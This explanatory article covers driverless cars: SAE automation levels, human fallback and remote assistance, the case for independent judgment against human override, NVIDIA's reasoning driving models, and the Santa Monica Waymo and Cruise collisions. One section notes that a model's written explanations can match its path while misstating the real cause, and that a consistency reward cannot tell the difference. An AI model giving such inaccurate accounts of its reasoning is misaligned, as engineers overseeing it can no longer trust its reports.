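# Can a self-driving car do without human help? Independent judgment, human override and the human fallback

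## What does it mean for a car to drive with no human to fall back on?

In a self-driving car, software does part or all of the driving, using cameras and often lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Engineers have run trials since the 1950s. A laboratory in Tsukuba, Japan, built a partly autonomous car in 1977, and Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh started a programme in 1984. In 2020, Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, began offering taxis with nobody at the wheel in a few limited areas.

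Driverless cars are already in regular commercial use. *No Mo' Waymo on California Freeways CA DMV Bans Waymo Fwy Driving* (Walford, 2026) reports that, by Waymo's own count, the company now provides more than half a million trips a week and runs a commercial service in 15 US cities. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) uses figures from California's regulator to report 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in the state in September 2026, about 51,000 a day.

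The label "self-driving" has no agreed meaning, though, and people apply it both to these taxis and to cars whose owners have to watch the road throughout the trip. The two differ most when the software cannot handle a situation, because the owner's car has a person in the driver's seat who has to take over and the taxi does not.

### The driving task and its limits

Most of the vocabulary comes from SAE International's *J3016* (2021), a standard that an association of transport engineers wrote for lawyers and journalists as well as engineers. The *driving task* is steering, braking and accelerating, plus watching the road and responding to it, moment by moment. It excludes deciding whether, when and where to travel, so a passenger who types in an address is not driving. An earlier edition, SAE International's *J3016* (2016), classes those decisions as strategic.

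An *automated driving system* is the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task while switched on. Software that steers and brakes but relies on a person to watch for hazards does not qualify, because watching for hazards is part of the driving task.

Every such system so far has been designed for a limited set of conditions, called its *operating domain* (in the standards, "operational design domain"). These conditions include places, types of road, speeds, weather and time of day. The domain can be very small. BMW's Personal Pilot L3, an option on its 7 Series saloon, took full control only on motorways at up to 60 km/h, according to electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026).

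The *fallback* is the person or system that must act when the driving system can no longer do its job. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, take two triggers for it from the SAE standard. The first is a failure that affects the driving, such as a dead sensor, and the second is an exit from the operating domain, such as when a car designed for clear weather meets fog. Either a person then takes over the driving, or the car comes to a *minimal risk condition*, which is a stable, stopped state that lowers the chance of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. For example, the car might stop on the hard shoulder with its hazard lights flashing. Brettin and colleagues avoid calling this state "safe" because some risk remains.

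### Who must act when the system fails?

SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0, where a person does everything, to 5. The levels describe how duties are divided between the person and the system, although most public discussion treats them as grades of cleverness. A car at a higher level may well drive worse than one at a lower level. When the system fails, a person must act at Levels 2 and 3, while the system itself must act at Levels 4 and 5.

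Suppose a self-driving car on a motorway approaches a row of cones that closes the lane in a pattern its software cannot handle.

At Level 2 the person in the driver's seat must act. The software has been steering and controlling the speed, but the person was supposed to be watching the road the whole time, and should see the cones whether or not a warning sounds. *Driving Automation Definitions*, an online gloss on *J3016*, gives a plain rule of thumb: "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving."

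At Level 3 the system performs the whole driving task, so the person may look away from the road. When the system reaches its limit, it issues a request to intervene, and the person must take the wheel in good time. According to the table in Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, the person must also respond to a vehicle fault that affects the driving, and it is the person who decides whether and how to bring the car to a minimal risk condition.

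If a Level 4 system cannot get past the cones, it must itself stop the car in a minimal risk condition. It cannot count on anyone to respond, because the car may be empty or its passenger may be asleep on the back seat.

At Level 5, the system has the same duty but is no longer limited to a particular operating domain. A reseller's listing for the standard's September 2026 revision, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), describes Level 5 as automated driving under all conditions in which humans can drive. No system had reached Level 5 by late 2025, and the driverless services of 2026 still operate only in particular cities.

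Carmakers advertise "Level 2+" systems, and electrive reports that BMW is now concentrating on them. The chair of the committee behind J3016 rejected the idea in an interview with the industry magazine Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), saying "There are no in-betweens!" Either the person in the driver's seat is still driving, or the system drives and the person is a standby or a passenger. A clear line is useful because a driver who is unsure which of these applies may look away at the wrong moment. One car can still change level during a trip, for instance by offering Level 3 on a motorway and Level 2 on the streets beyond the exit.

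A car that drives with no human to fall back on is, in these terms, a car at Level 4 or 5.

### Four places for a human

A person can stand in four different relations to such software, and late 2026 offers a working example of each.

The *supervising driver* sits at the wheel and must watch the road all the time while the software drives. This is the Level 2 arrangement, by far the most familiar one. In China, 70.5 percent of new passenger cars had Level 2 functions by July 2026, according to an official figure in Xinhua's *Chinese smart cars accelerate from test track to commercial competition* (2026). The best-known Level 2 product is Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised). TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026) explains that although the software can change lanes and make turns, the person behind the wheel is responsible at all times.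 Tesla added "Supervised" to the name after California regulators accused it of misleading customers, according to Osmonbekov's *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer* (2026). Lambert's *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (2026) reports that the company now sells the software in Europe as Tesla Assisted Driving, after German objections to the earlier name.

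The *standby driver* also sits at the wheel but may look away, and must take over when the system signals. This arrangement, called Level 3, is rare. BMW Group's *Road to autonomous driving* told buyers of the Personal Pilot to be ready to resume control "within a few seconds", for instance at roadworks. Mercedes-Benz withdrew its Level 3 feature in January 2026, and the next month electrive reported that BMW planned to drop its own in the spring update of the 7 Series. Both companies had apparently concluded that the technology was expensive and worked in few situations.

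China is moving cautiously the other way. Its industry ministry approved two Level 3 models in December 2025. The Arcfox Alpha S has been running since January 2026 as a pilot fleet on designated routes, including the expressway to Beijing's Daxing airport, and had covered more than 150,000 km by 16 October, according to Xinhua. Changan's Deepal SL03 is limited to certain expressways in Chongqing. No third model had joined them by late October, if the list in *我国获批L3级自动驾驶车型有哪些？* by the motoring blog 汽车显微镜 (2026) is correct. An executive at Changan expects mass production at Level 3 in 2027, according to Gasgoo's *Changan's Zhang Xiaoyu* (2026). General Motors plans an "eyes-off" system for the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ, according to Walford (2026) in *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*.

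The *remote helper* is elsewhere, connected to the car over a wireless network. The job takes two forms that are easily confused. In *remote driving*, a distant person drives the car in real time, typically with a steering wheel, pedals and the car's camera feeds. In *remote assistance*, the distant person sends information or advice, such as a suggested path around a parked lorry, while the system keeps driving. Waymo's cars use remote assistance, and the system may reject the advice, according to the company's *Advice, not control* (2026).

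A vehicle's level of automation depends on the kind of help it gets. The same interview (Autonomous Vehicle Engineering, 2021) covers a driverless vehicle that needs help to pass an obstruction. If someone in the operations centre steers it past by joystick, the vehicle counts as Level 3 because a human is driving. If that person only sends instructions and the vehicle carries out the manoeuvre, it counts as Level 4.

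A company can employ remote assistants and still run cars that have no human fallback as the standards define it. The British standards body BSI (2023) defines remote assistance as excluding the driving task, the fallback and any immediate safety-critical intervention. Philip Koopman, an engineer who works on the safety of automated vehicles, commented on an industry consortium's guidance in AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving*. He said that with remote assistance, "the vehicle itself retains full responsibility for safe operation". He worried that a vehicle might not call for help because it is "driving confused without realizing it".

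The *passenger* has no part in the driving task. Waymo's riders are passengers, and so are those of Tesla's Robotaxi, a taxi service separate from the supervised software that Tesla sells to car owners. Robotaxi opened in Fort Worth, Texas, on 2 November 2026. IT之家's *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启* (2026) counts Fort Worth as the seventh city where the cars carry no safety staff, after Austin, Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa. A report the same day, 界面新闻's *特斯拉无人驾驶网约车服务已在美国8个城市运营* (2026), gives eight cities in Texas, Florida and California. The seven cities without safety staff are all in Texas or Florida, so the eighth is presumably the Californian one. A passenger in an ordinary car could grab the steering wheel in an emergency, but Tesla's new Cybercab does not have one (Dow, *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel*, 2026).

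### Two arguments

On 5 November 2026 three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day a video showed another Waymo car trying to get around highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the company's driverless freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred its driverless cars from every freeway in the state from 11 November. Waymo said the construction-zone encounters had caused no collisions or injuries. It also paused freeway rides in its other markets, but its service on city streets continues.

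People might naturally respond to these incidents by saying that the cars needed to understand what they were looking at, or that somebody should have been able to stop them. There is a general argument for each response.

The first argument asks for independent judgment:

1. When a car has no usable human fallback, its automated driving system is the last safeguard. Whatever the system gets wrong, nobody else will put right in time.
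2. Roads keep producing situations that nobody planned for.
3. Handling such situations safely takes judgment: working out what an unfamiliar scene calls for, where no rehearsed response fits.
4. Therefore the system's judgment must be reliable by itself.

The first premise refers to a "usable" fallback, and neither a sleeping passenger nor a remote assistant is one if the trouble will be over before they can act. The conclusion states only what a driverless car would need to have, so someone could accept the whole argument and still believe that no car on the road today has it.

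The opposing argument asks for human correction:

1. Nobody has shown that any system's judgment is reliable enough to go without human help.
2. While that remains so, and lives depend on the outcome, a person should be able to correct the system's mistakes.
3. Therefore a person should be able to correct the car.

"Correcting" a self-driving car can mean several things. The strongest form is an *override*, a human command that replaces what the system would otherwise do, such as taking the wheel or ordering the car to stop. Advice that the system may reject is a weaker form. People who want a human to be able to correct the car may also have different people in mind, from a driver with a foot over the brake to an operator in another city.

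Both sides can accept that if no human is able to step in, the car's judgment has to be good enough alone. Defenders of the first argument take the absence of a human as given, since a driverless taxi is meant to carry people who cannot or would rather not drive, and conclude that engineers have to make the car reliable enough. Their opponents start from the same conditional but argue that because this reliability is unproven, the human should not have been removed. They dispute the starting point of premise 1, that the car has no usable fallback, because they see this as a choice that a company made and could reverse. They don't need to deny premises 2 and 3, and they often rely on them, since a world full of surprises is a good reason to want a second opinion.

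Critics dispute both premises of the argument for human correction. An operator with millions of driverless trips will contest the first by pointing to its record. Others grant that the proof is missing but dispute the second, which depends on the unstated assumption that a person with the power to correct the car would use it in time and be right more often than wrong. If that assumption is false, adding the person brings no benefit and could make the car more dangerous.

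The first argument also has critics who want no human in the loop at all. An engineer might weaken premise 2 by saying that a narrow enough operating domain keeps out most surprises, or deny premise 3 by saying that handling the rest takes trained skill rather than judgment. The car could also stop whenever it is unsure. If stopping were always possible and safe, it would be a fallback that needed no human and little judgment, and the conclusion would not follow even if all three premises were true.

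## Does safe driving need reasoning, or will trained skill do?

The argument for independent judgment depends heavily on its third premise, that unfamiliar situations require judgment. Critics reply that trained skill will be enough to handle them. The two sides disagree partly because people use "judgment" for at least four different things drivers do, and software has progressed much further on some than on others.

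### Four kinds of judgment

When the car ahead brakes hard, the driver behind has to brake too. This *fast reaction* takes almost no reasoning, and its success depends on how soon and how firmly the driver brakes. Software has an advantage because it does not get tired, look at a phone or have to move a foot from one pedal to the other. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) presents a computer model of how people brake and swerve. Removing the foot movement from the model made the simulated driver brake about 0.2 seconds sooner. At 30 mph, a car travels nearly three metres in that time.

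*Anticipation* means acting on a danger before it appears. A driver passing a parked ice-cream van slows down even if no child is in sight, because ice-cream vans attract children and hide them. The van is indirect evidence of danger, and if nobody runs out, the driver never learns whether slowing down was necessary.

A third skill is *reading other people's intentions*. A pedestrian at the kerb may be about to cross or may be waiting for the car to go by, and the only clue may be a glance or half a step back. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a driving model that writes out its reasons, and whose training scenarios include pedestrians who hold back to let the car through. A driver who missed the purpose of the highway patrol cars on Interstate 280 would have taken them for slow vehicles to overtake.

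Finally, a driver sometimes has to decide when to break a traffic rule. Suppose a lorry is unloading in a narrow street with a solid line down the middle, and the oncoming lane is empty. Most people would cross the line slowly. Software that learns by copying drivers may see few good examples of this. The people who label NVIDIA's training clips first discard any that show illegal or unsafe driving, which probably removes sensible rule-breaking along with the reckless kind. Engineers can write exceptions into the software, but then they have made the judgment in advance, and only for the cases they thought of. A rule can also be too lax. Where the limit is 25 mph, a careful driver would go slower outside a school at drop-off time.

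### Are rare situations beyond trained skill?

The case for reasoning begins with the "long tail" of rare events. More driving covers more of them, but never all. Suppose there are a thousand kinds of odd situation, and a car meets each kind once in 10 million miles. A fleet will then meet one of them every 10,000 miles on average. After 220 million miles it will have met each kind about 22 times, which may be enough to learn from. But it won't have met most of the kinds that turn up once in a billion miles, and nobody knows how many of those there are.

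People meeting such an event for the first time can use what they know from outside driving. They know that a mattress is soft and a ladder is not, and that someone waving both arms beside a smoking car wants the traffic to stop. On this view, a car needs something like that common sense, which no amount of driving practice will supply. NVIDIA argued similarly when it launched its Alpamayo models in January 2026. According to GamesBeat's *Nvidia unveils Alpamayo family of open AI models for autonomous vehicles*, the company holds that the hardest cases require models that can reason about cause and effect, especially in situations outside their training. NVIDIA sells the chips that such models run on, so it has an interest in the conclusion.

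Engineers can reply that a narrow operating domain excludes snow, mountain tracks and level crossings, and that within it a network does not need to have been trained on the exact scene. The car should respond in roughly the same way to a sofa, a ladder or a fallen branch in the lane, by slowing down and going around it if there is room. It does not need to identify the object, because anything solid and unexplained is a reason to slow down.

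Trained skill works as long as scenes that look alike call for the same action. This is mostly true of debris, but often not of things people have arranged for a purpose. A row of cones across a slip road closes it, while the same cones stacked on the verge leave it open. The difference is what the road crew intended, and a driver who doesn't understand that can make a mistake even with no obstacle nearby.

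The record of driverless cars since 2020 fits this division fairly well. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that Waymo's own research, covering more than 220 million miles without a human driver, found 94 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse. The prediction that cars could not drive the public in ordinary city traffic without human-like common sense was wrong, unless Waymo's cars already have some. Remote assistants also contributed to this record, so some of the judgment behind it may have been human.

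The failures cluster in scenes whose meaning isn't clear from their shapes alone. In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, 2026). Less than five months later, three of its cars drove into the closure on US Route 101. Waymo's cars also kept passing stopped school buses after a software update meant to prevent it (Reuters, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026).

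Roadworks and school buses are part of an ordinary week's driving, and Waymo knew about its problems with both before the later incidents, so a lack of warning cannot explain the repeats. Crash statistics can easily miss failures of this kind, because a car can drive into a closed lane without hitting anything. When the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety published research in July 2026 that supported Waymo's crash figures, Streetsblog SF (2026) pointed out that the research covered only collisions.

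Trained skill has done much to keep cars from hitting things, but has been less successful at recognising the purpose of a scene. Whether reasoning would fix the second problem depends on what the new reasoning models actually do.

### How a reasoning model drives

A *driving policy* is the part of the software that uses sensor data to determine what the car should do next. In older designs, separate modules detect objects, predict how they will move and plan a path, and engineers specify by hand what each module passes on. An *end-to-end* policy replaces these modules with neural networks trained together on recordings of human driving to turn camera images directly into a path. This is quick, but the recordings don't include the drivers' reasons for what they did. If a driver slowed near a school, the network has to infer from the images alone whether the cause was the children, the sign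 or a bend in the road.

A *vision-language-action model* starts from the kind of AI that can answer questions about pictures, and adds driving to it. EMMA, a research model that Waymo published in 2024, applied a model of this family to understanding scenes and predicting paths. *Alpamayo-R1* also makes the model write a short explanation before it produces a path. It works in a cycle:

1. The model takes in two seconds of video from two forward-facing cameras, together with the car's own recent movement.
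2. Its language part writes an explanation that names a decision and the causes of it. At an all-way stop, for example, it wrote that the car was stopping for the sign and had to yield to two vehicles in the intersection.
3. A separate decoder starts from random noise and refines it, in ten steps by default, into a series of accelerations and turns covering about the next six seconds. The decoder uses both the video and the explanation.
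4. The car sets off along that path, and the cycle begins again with newer video.

The explanations come from training on 700,000 video clips, which people and other AI models labelled with a decision and its causes. Earlier collections had two faults. Some labels cited causes that explained nothing, such as sunny weather, and others cited events later in the clip, which the driver could not have known about. NVIDIA therefore lets its labellers cite only what was visible in the two seconds before the decision. This rule keeps later events out of the explanations, but it also excludes earlier ones that may matter, such as passing a crossing guard ten seconds before the decision.

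The researchers compared this model with one they had trained to produce paths alone. They measured the average distance, over six seconds, between the path a human driver took and the closest of six paths each model proposed. With explanations, that distance fell from 0.99 to 0.87 metres on difficult scenes and from 0.83 to 0.79 metres in the broader test set. This pattern fits the view that reasoning matters most in unusual situations, although 12 centimetres is a modest improvement. Staying close to a human's path is also only loosely related to safety, and the measure counts only the best of six proposed paths, although a car can drive only one.

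A tougher test put the model in control of a simulated car for 75 difficult scenes of 20 seconds each. The car left the road 35 percent less often than with the path-only model and had 25 percent fewer close encounters with other road users. Those road users followed recorded movements and could not respond to the car, so the test gives little evidence of how well the model negotiates with other drivers, such as over who goes first.

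On a real vehicle, the whole cycle, including writing out the reasoning, took 99 milliseconds. A car moves about 75 centimetres in that time at 17 mph, and just under three metres at 65 mph. A human driver takes about twice as long just to move a foot between pedals. Longer explanations would take longer to write, but some research models save time by reasoning only when a scene seems to need it.

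#### Do the reasons match the driving?

A written reason is useful to a safety engineer only if it relates to what the car does. NVIDIA found that after the first stage of training, the model's explanations sometimes included causes that were not in the scene and sometimes contradicted the path that followed them.

To reduce the contradictions, the researchers added a stage of reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for good outputs. One reward was for consistency. A program translated each path into simple actions, such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", and compared them with the action described in the text. The model scored one point if both the speed and the steering matched, and nothing otherwise. Reinforcement learning improved consistency by 37 percent.

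This check can show that the car's action matches the explanation, but not that the explanation gives the real reason for the action. If the text is "slowing for the pedestrian" and the path slows down, the model gets its point even if a shadow on the road caused the braking. To test whether the pedestrian was the cause, one would have to remove the pedestrian, leave everything else in place and see whether the car still slows.

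The reasoning also comes from imitation. NVIDIA's researchers say one weakness of the first training stage is that the model may "memorize common reasoning patterns" and fail in new situations. Such a model would have learned to produce plausible sentences about driving the same way the older policies learned to produce plausible paths. The line between reasoning and trained skill is therefore less sharp than people in the debate assume, and whether a model writes in sentences is not a reliable way to tell which one it is using.

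Newer work makes reasoning and trained skill even harder to separate. In June, NVIDIA (2026) announced Alpamayo 2 Super, a model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) that takes input from cameras covering all sides of the car. It is designed as a "teacher model" whose abilities developers can pass on to smaller models that run in the vehicle. NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* suggests using it to label driving clips and to assess the output of smaller models. Much of the slow reasoning could then happen in a data centre months before the trip, and the car would use the results as trained skill. Similarly, a learner driver works out why a junction is dangerous, and years later slows down there without thinking.

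### The Santa Monica collision

On 23 January 2026 a Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. The collision has become the best-known test case for whether quick reactions are enough, because Waymo and its critics agree that the car braked fast but disagree about whether it drove well.

The fullest account is NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report from the US agency that investigates transport accidents. At about 8:30 a.m., the Waymo dropped off a passenger at a stop sign in front of the school, then turned left into 24th Street with nobody on board. Five cars were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the fifth car and ran across the road between it and a large Chevrolet Suburban just ahead. The Waymo, travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h),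 braked but struck her near its front right headlight. She fell, got up and walked to the kerb.

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) adds that the system detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed the car to under 6 mph before contact. In the company's model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. A car's kinetic energy rises with the square of its speed, so the actual impact had less than a fifth of the energy of the simulated one. Waymo said this demonstrated its system's "material safety benefit".

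The comparison uses a model called NIEON, short for a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict. It estimates how soon a sober person who is already looking at the danger would respond. That is a demanding standard for reactions, since many real drivers are tired or looking elsewhere. In *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), Waymo used the model as a pass mark for its software, and set a faster response time for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for conflicts with other vehicles. Waymo (2022) reports that in a set of simulated crashes, the model driver avoided 62.5 percent and the Waymo system 75 percent.

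But the simulated human in this comparison starts from the Waymo's position, at the Waymo's speed, and responds only once the child appears. The comparison doesn't test whether a good driver would have been going more slowly by then. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2026), a study of Waymo's system in reconstructed fatal crashes, also distinguishes avoiding a conflict in the first place from responding to one, and measures the response.

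Koopman's *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* argues that a robotaxi should be compared with a careful and competent driver who adjusts to visible risks before anything goes wrong. He writes that a child appearing from between cars near a school is not a freak event: "it's called a Friday at school dropoff". He also told Axios, in *Robot vs. human* (2026), that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records. In the same article, Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to the federal vehicle regulator, wanted to know what the girl had been doing before she came into view and asked Waymo to release the video. The article quotes no verdict from her.

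By a rough calculation, the Waymo would have stopped just short of the girl if it had been going 15 mph instead of 17 and had braked just as hard from the same spot. Under steady braking, the distance a car needs is proportional to the difference between the squares of its starting and finishing speeds. Slowing from 17 mph to 6 mph takes 17² − 6² = 253 units of distance, while stopping from 15 mph takes 15² = 225. The simulated human in Waymo's model slows only from 17 to 14 mph, which takes 93 units, enough to stop from a little under 10 mph. By this estimate, the Waymo's quick reaction raised the speed from which it could stop in time by about 6 mph. A person with ordinary reactions who drove past the queue at 9 mph would have done better than the Waymo.

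The calculations are approximate, but the main factor they leave out, the girl's movement across the car's path, is another reason to drive slowly. She came from the car's left and was hit near its right headlight, so she had already crossed most of its width. A slower car would have arrived slightly later and might have missed her.

In Waymo's defence, the car was going 17 mph, well below the 25 mph limit there. It may have been driving cautiously, or it may still have been accelerating after its turn only a few car lengths back. Koopman notes that nobody outside the company knows whether the system had adapted to the scene.

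Accounts differ on whether the car was speeding. College Towns' *Waymo Hits a Kid Walking to School*, based on a visit to the school, concludes that it was speeding in a 15 mph zone, but the NTSB places the crash about 40 feet past the end of that zone. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* (2026) argues that the car was probably over the limit moments earlier. This is plausible, since at a steady 17 mph it would have left the zone only 1.6 seconds before the crash. If it was still accelerating, though, it may have been under 15 mph inside the zone. The answer matters more for the law than for the question of judgment, because a driver who slows down only where a sign requires it has not anticipated anything.

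There were cues to anticipate danger, as the vehicle regulator, NHTSA (2026), lists other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles near the scene. NHTSA is investigating whether the car "exercised appropriate caution", and the NTSB's preliminary report does not determine the probable cause. On the published facts, Waymo's claim about reaction time is believable, but Koopman's criticism still holds because a careful driver had good reason to pass that queue at less than 17 mph.

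In June 2026 Waymo introduced a better tool for testing this, a reference driver called ReD, developed with Delft University of Technology (Waymo, 2026). ReD can also represent a competent driver who sees a risk coming and stays out of the conflict, unlike models that deal only with last-second manoeuvres. A fair rerun of the Santa Monica collision would start ReD at the stop sign on Pearl Street and let it set its own speed past the queue.

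### Can training teach a car to expect a hidden child?

Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, built almost the same scene in simulation. They took real street recordings, inserted a vehicle that blocked the view, and had a pedestrian step out from behind it between 1.1 and 2 seconds before a collision would occur. Each scene had a second version with the same vehicle but no pedestrian. They then trained two publicly available models, AutoVLA and ReCogDrive, on examples from a rule-based expert. In both versions, the expert slowed before reaching the hiding place, and it braked again only if someone came out. After each of five rounds, the researchers trained the models further on the timings they still failed.

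AutoVLA's collision-free rate rose from 26 to 58 percent and ReCogDrive's from 39 to 77 percent on scenes kept out of training. On a full-sized car, ReCogDrive went from one safe passage in five attempts to four in five, an encouraging result but from far too few attempts to settle anything. Both models learned to slow down before the hidden spot, but their braking remained weak once the pedestrian had appeared. In Santa Monica, by contrast, the car braked well but, if Koopman is right, approached too fast.

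The result counts against the view that anticipation requires general common sense. Models far smaller than NVIDIA's latest learned a good deal of anticipation from about 2,100 constructed scenes, each with its twin. But the researchers chose the hazard, and the expert already knew the right response. This kind of training helps with dangers that somebody has thought to build into a scene. The car still has to recognise that something is wrong when it meets any other danger.

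When Luo and colleagues left the twin scenes out of the training, the collision-free rate rose to 94 percent because the model had started braking even when there was no one to brake for.

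## Can a car that is unsure simply stop?

The usual reply to the argument for independent judgment is that a car can brake when in doubt, although braking for a person who isn't there is a fault in a driving model. A car that can always stop safely only needs to detect that something is wrong, stop, and wait for somebody to sort it out. Every Level 4 car relies on this approach to some extent, because its system has to reach a minimal risk condition without human help.

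### How a car brings itself to a stop

A *minimal risk manoeuvre* is the driving that takes a car from normal traffic to that stopped state. It has four steps:

1. The system detects a fault or a reason for doubt. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, list nearly 30 possible triggers. Besides failures, such as a lost radio connection, and exits from the operating domain, these include events that the designers never considered.
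2. The system chooses a place to stop, which may be the lane the car is in, the hard shoulder or somewhere off the road.
3. The car drives there and brakes. The original fault may have disabled something important, so the car needs backup brakes, steering and power. Kröger and Brettin recommend backups of a different design where possible, since two identical parts can fail for the same reason.
4. The car turns on its hazard lights and calls for help from a remote operator or a crew who can come to it.

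Where the car stops depends on how much of it still works. Cruise (2024), a General Motors subsidiary, filed a report with California regulators that includes the fault scale it used for its San Francisco robotaxis. With a mild fault, the car finished its trip and returned to the depot. With a more serious one, it pulled over. If part of the main driving system failed, a backup slowed the car gradually and steered it away from places such as intersections. If the main system failed completely, the car braked quickly in its own lane. A car with the worst fault therefore has the fewest places to stop, and may have to stop in a bad one.

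### When and where to stop

The simplest manoeuvre is to brake in a straight line. Brettin and colleagues describe an earlier simulation by some of the same researchers, in which a remotely driven car lost its connection on a city street with another vehicle behind it. They varied how hard the car braked and how quickly the driver behind reacted, and concluded that straight-line braking was unsafe. In their view, a car that brakes without analysing its surroundings is not performing a minimal risk manoeuvre, even if it happens to stop somewhere harmless.

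A bad stopping place is much more dangerous in faster traffic. Suppose a car has stopped in its lane, and the next driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes firmly, at 7 metres per second squared. That driver needs about 26 metres to stop at 25 mph and about 104 metres at 65 mph. At night, according to research cited in the Cruise report, people take two to three seconds to react to something unexpected, which adds roughly 15 to 45 metres at 65 mph.

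A car stopped in a motorway lane might be safer if it crawled to the shoulder, but Kröger and Brettin point out that moving it is also risky. The damaged car could swerve into a faster lane, or the remote operator could lose the connection halfway. Other drivers may also have started to steer around the stationary car and not expect it to move. Which option is less dangerous depends on the fault, the traffic and the distance to the shoulder. Either the system has to assess these factors at the time, or an engineer has to do so years earlier when writing its rules.

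Deciding when to stop is harder still, because the system first has to detect that it is in trouble. NHTSA's (2026) notice of Waymo's June recall describes software that could let a car enter a closed freeway construction zone and continue at speed. The car may have excellent brakes and a clear shoulder, but nothing triggers a stop. Engineers could catch more of these cases by lowering the threshold for stopping, but the car would then also stop unnecessarily more often, and every stop in traffic creates some danger.

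### The Cruise collision

The best-known failure of a minimal risk manoeuvre happened in San Francisco on the evening of 2 October 2023. An empty Cruise car was crossing an intersection beside a human-driven Nissan. A woman crossing the street against the pedestrian signal had passed in front of the Cruise car and stopped in the Nissan's lane. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph and threw her in front of the Cruise car, and the Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car began braking a quarter of a second before it reached her, struck her at 18.6 mph and ran over her with a front wheel. It stopped less than two seconds after the impact.

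The car stayed still for about a twentieth of a second, then moved to get out of traffic, dragging the woman about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph.

Cruise commissioned an investigation from the law firm Quinn Emanuel. The engineering consultancy Exponent did its technical analysis and traced the second movement to two errors. The software's possible responses to a collision included an emergency stop and a milder one, in which the car pulled over in the outermost lane. It determined which side of the car had been hit from the last tracked position of the other object. The woman was on the ground, and the relevant lidar sensors could detect only her raised leg, so the software placed her beside the car instead of in front of it and recorded a side impact. It therefore chose the milder response.

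The other error was in the map, which had the edge of the outermost lane wrong. The car was already in that lane and could have stayed there, but because of the error the software kept it moving to reach the lane.

The car stopped for good only because the woman's body resisted its movement, which made its wheels turn by different amounts. The software treated this as a fault in the vehicle. The software never identified the person under the car, although a side camera showed her feet and lower legs the whole time.

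Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed, so the parts had apparently worked as designed. It also concluded that an alert human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking. This takes no unusual skill, because a driver who has just seen someone fall in front of the bumper and can no longer see her will suspect that she is under the car.

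The collision seems to support the argument for independent judgment, but a critic could reply that a simple rule would have been enough. A car programmed to stay still after hitting anything that might be a person would not have needed to understand where she was. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes a similar remedy. The company recalled the software on 950 driverless systems and said that with the update the car would have remained stationary. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) similarly recommends that after a collision a car wait briefly for remote assistance, and that it not move until the position of every vulnerable person nearby is clear.

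Such a rule would probably have prevented the dragging, but engineers had a reason not to adopt it earlier. Cruise's cars had been heavily criticized for stopping in the road and blocking traffic, and Koopman suggests that this pressure may have encouraged a design that moved out of the way quickly. That design helped keep traffic clear but made unsafe pullovers more likely.

The error was also rare enough that ordinary testing could miss it. Cruise estimated that a collision of this kind, with a risk of serious injury, could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven just over five million miles. At the estimated rate, the same error would have caused between 2 and 22 such collisions over the 220 million miles in Waymo's safety research.

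People who want a human to be able to correct the car can also point to this collision. Remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds, and one of them later recalled seeing the pedestrian on the bonnet and hearing the bumps. By then the car was already pulling over. The staff had information the software lacked, but under this design they could not act on it before the car moved.

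### Why does restarting take a person?

According to Kröger and Brettin, the international standard ISO 23793-1 always requires human interaction with the system for a car to resume operation after a minimal risk condition. The European Union's looser rules require confirmation that the cause of the stop is gone, but the system's own checks, an operator, or both can provide it.

It makes sense to involve a person because the car's self-check may depend on the same sensors and software that could not be trusted to handle the situation when it stopped. If a camera has failed in a way the car cannot detect, the car may report that it is ready to go. A remote operator can give a second opinion, but it is less independent than it seems, because most of what the operator sees comes from the car.

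Kröger and Brettin took five of their triggers and worked through what might follow, one yes-or-no question at a time, to find out what such an operator would face. They did this in two brainstorming sessions with at most eight participants, so the results are expert opinion and don't measure how often these situations occur. In most cases the car could begin the manoeuvre safely and reach a stop. But the operator could then have to choose between two unacceptable options, such as leaving the car in a dangerous lane or moving it when it might not steer properly.

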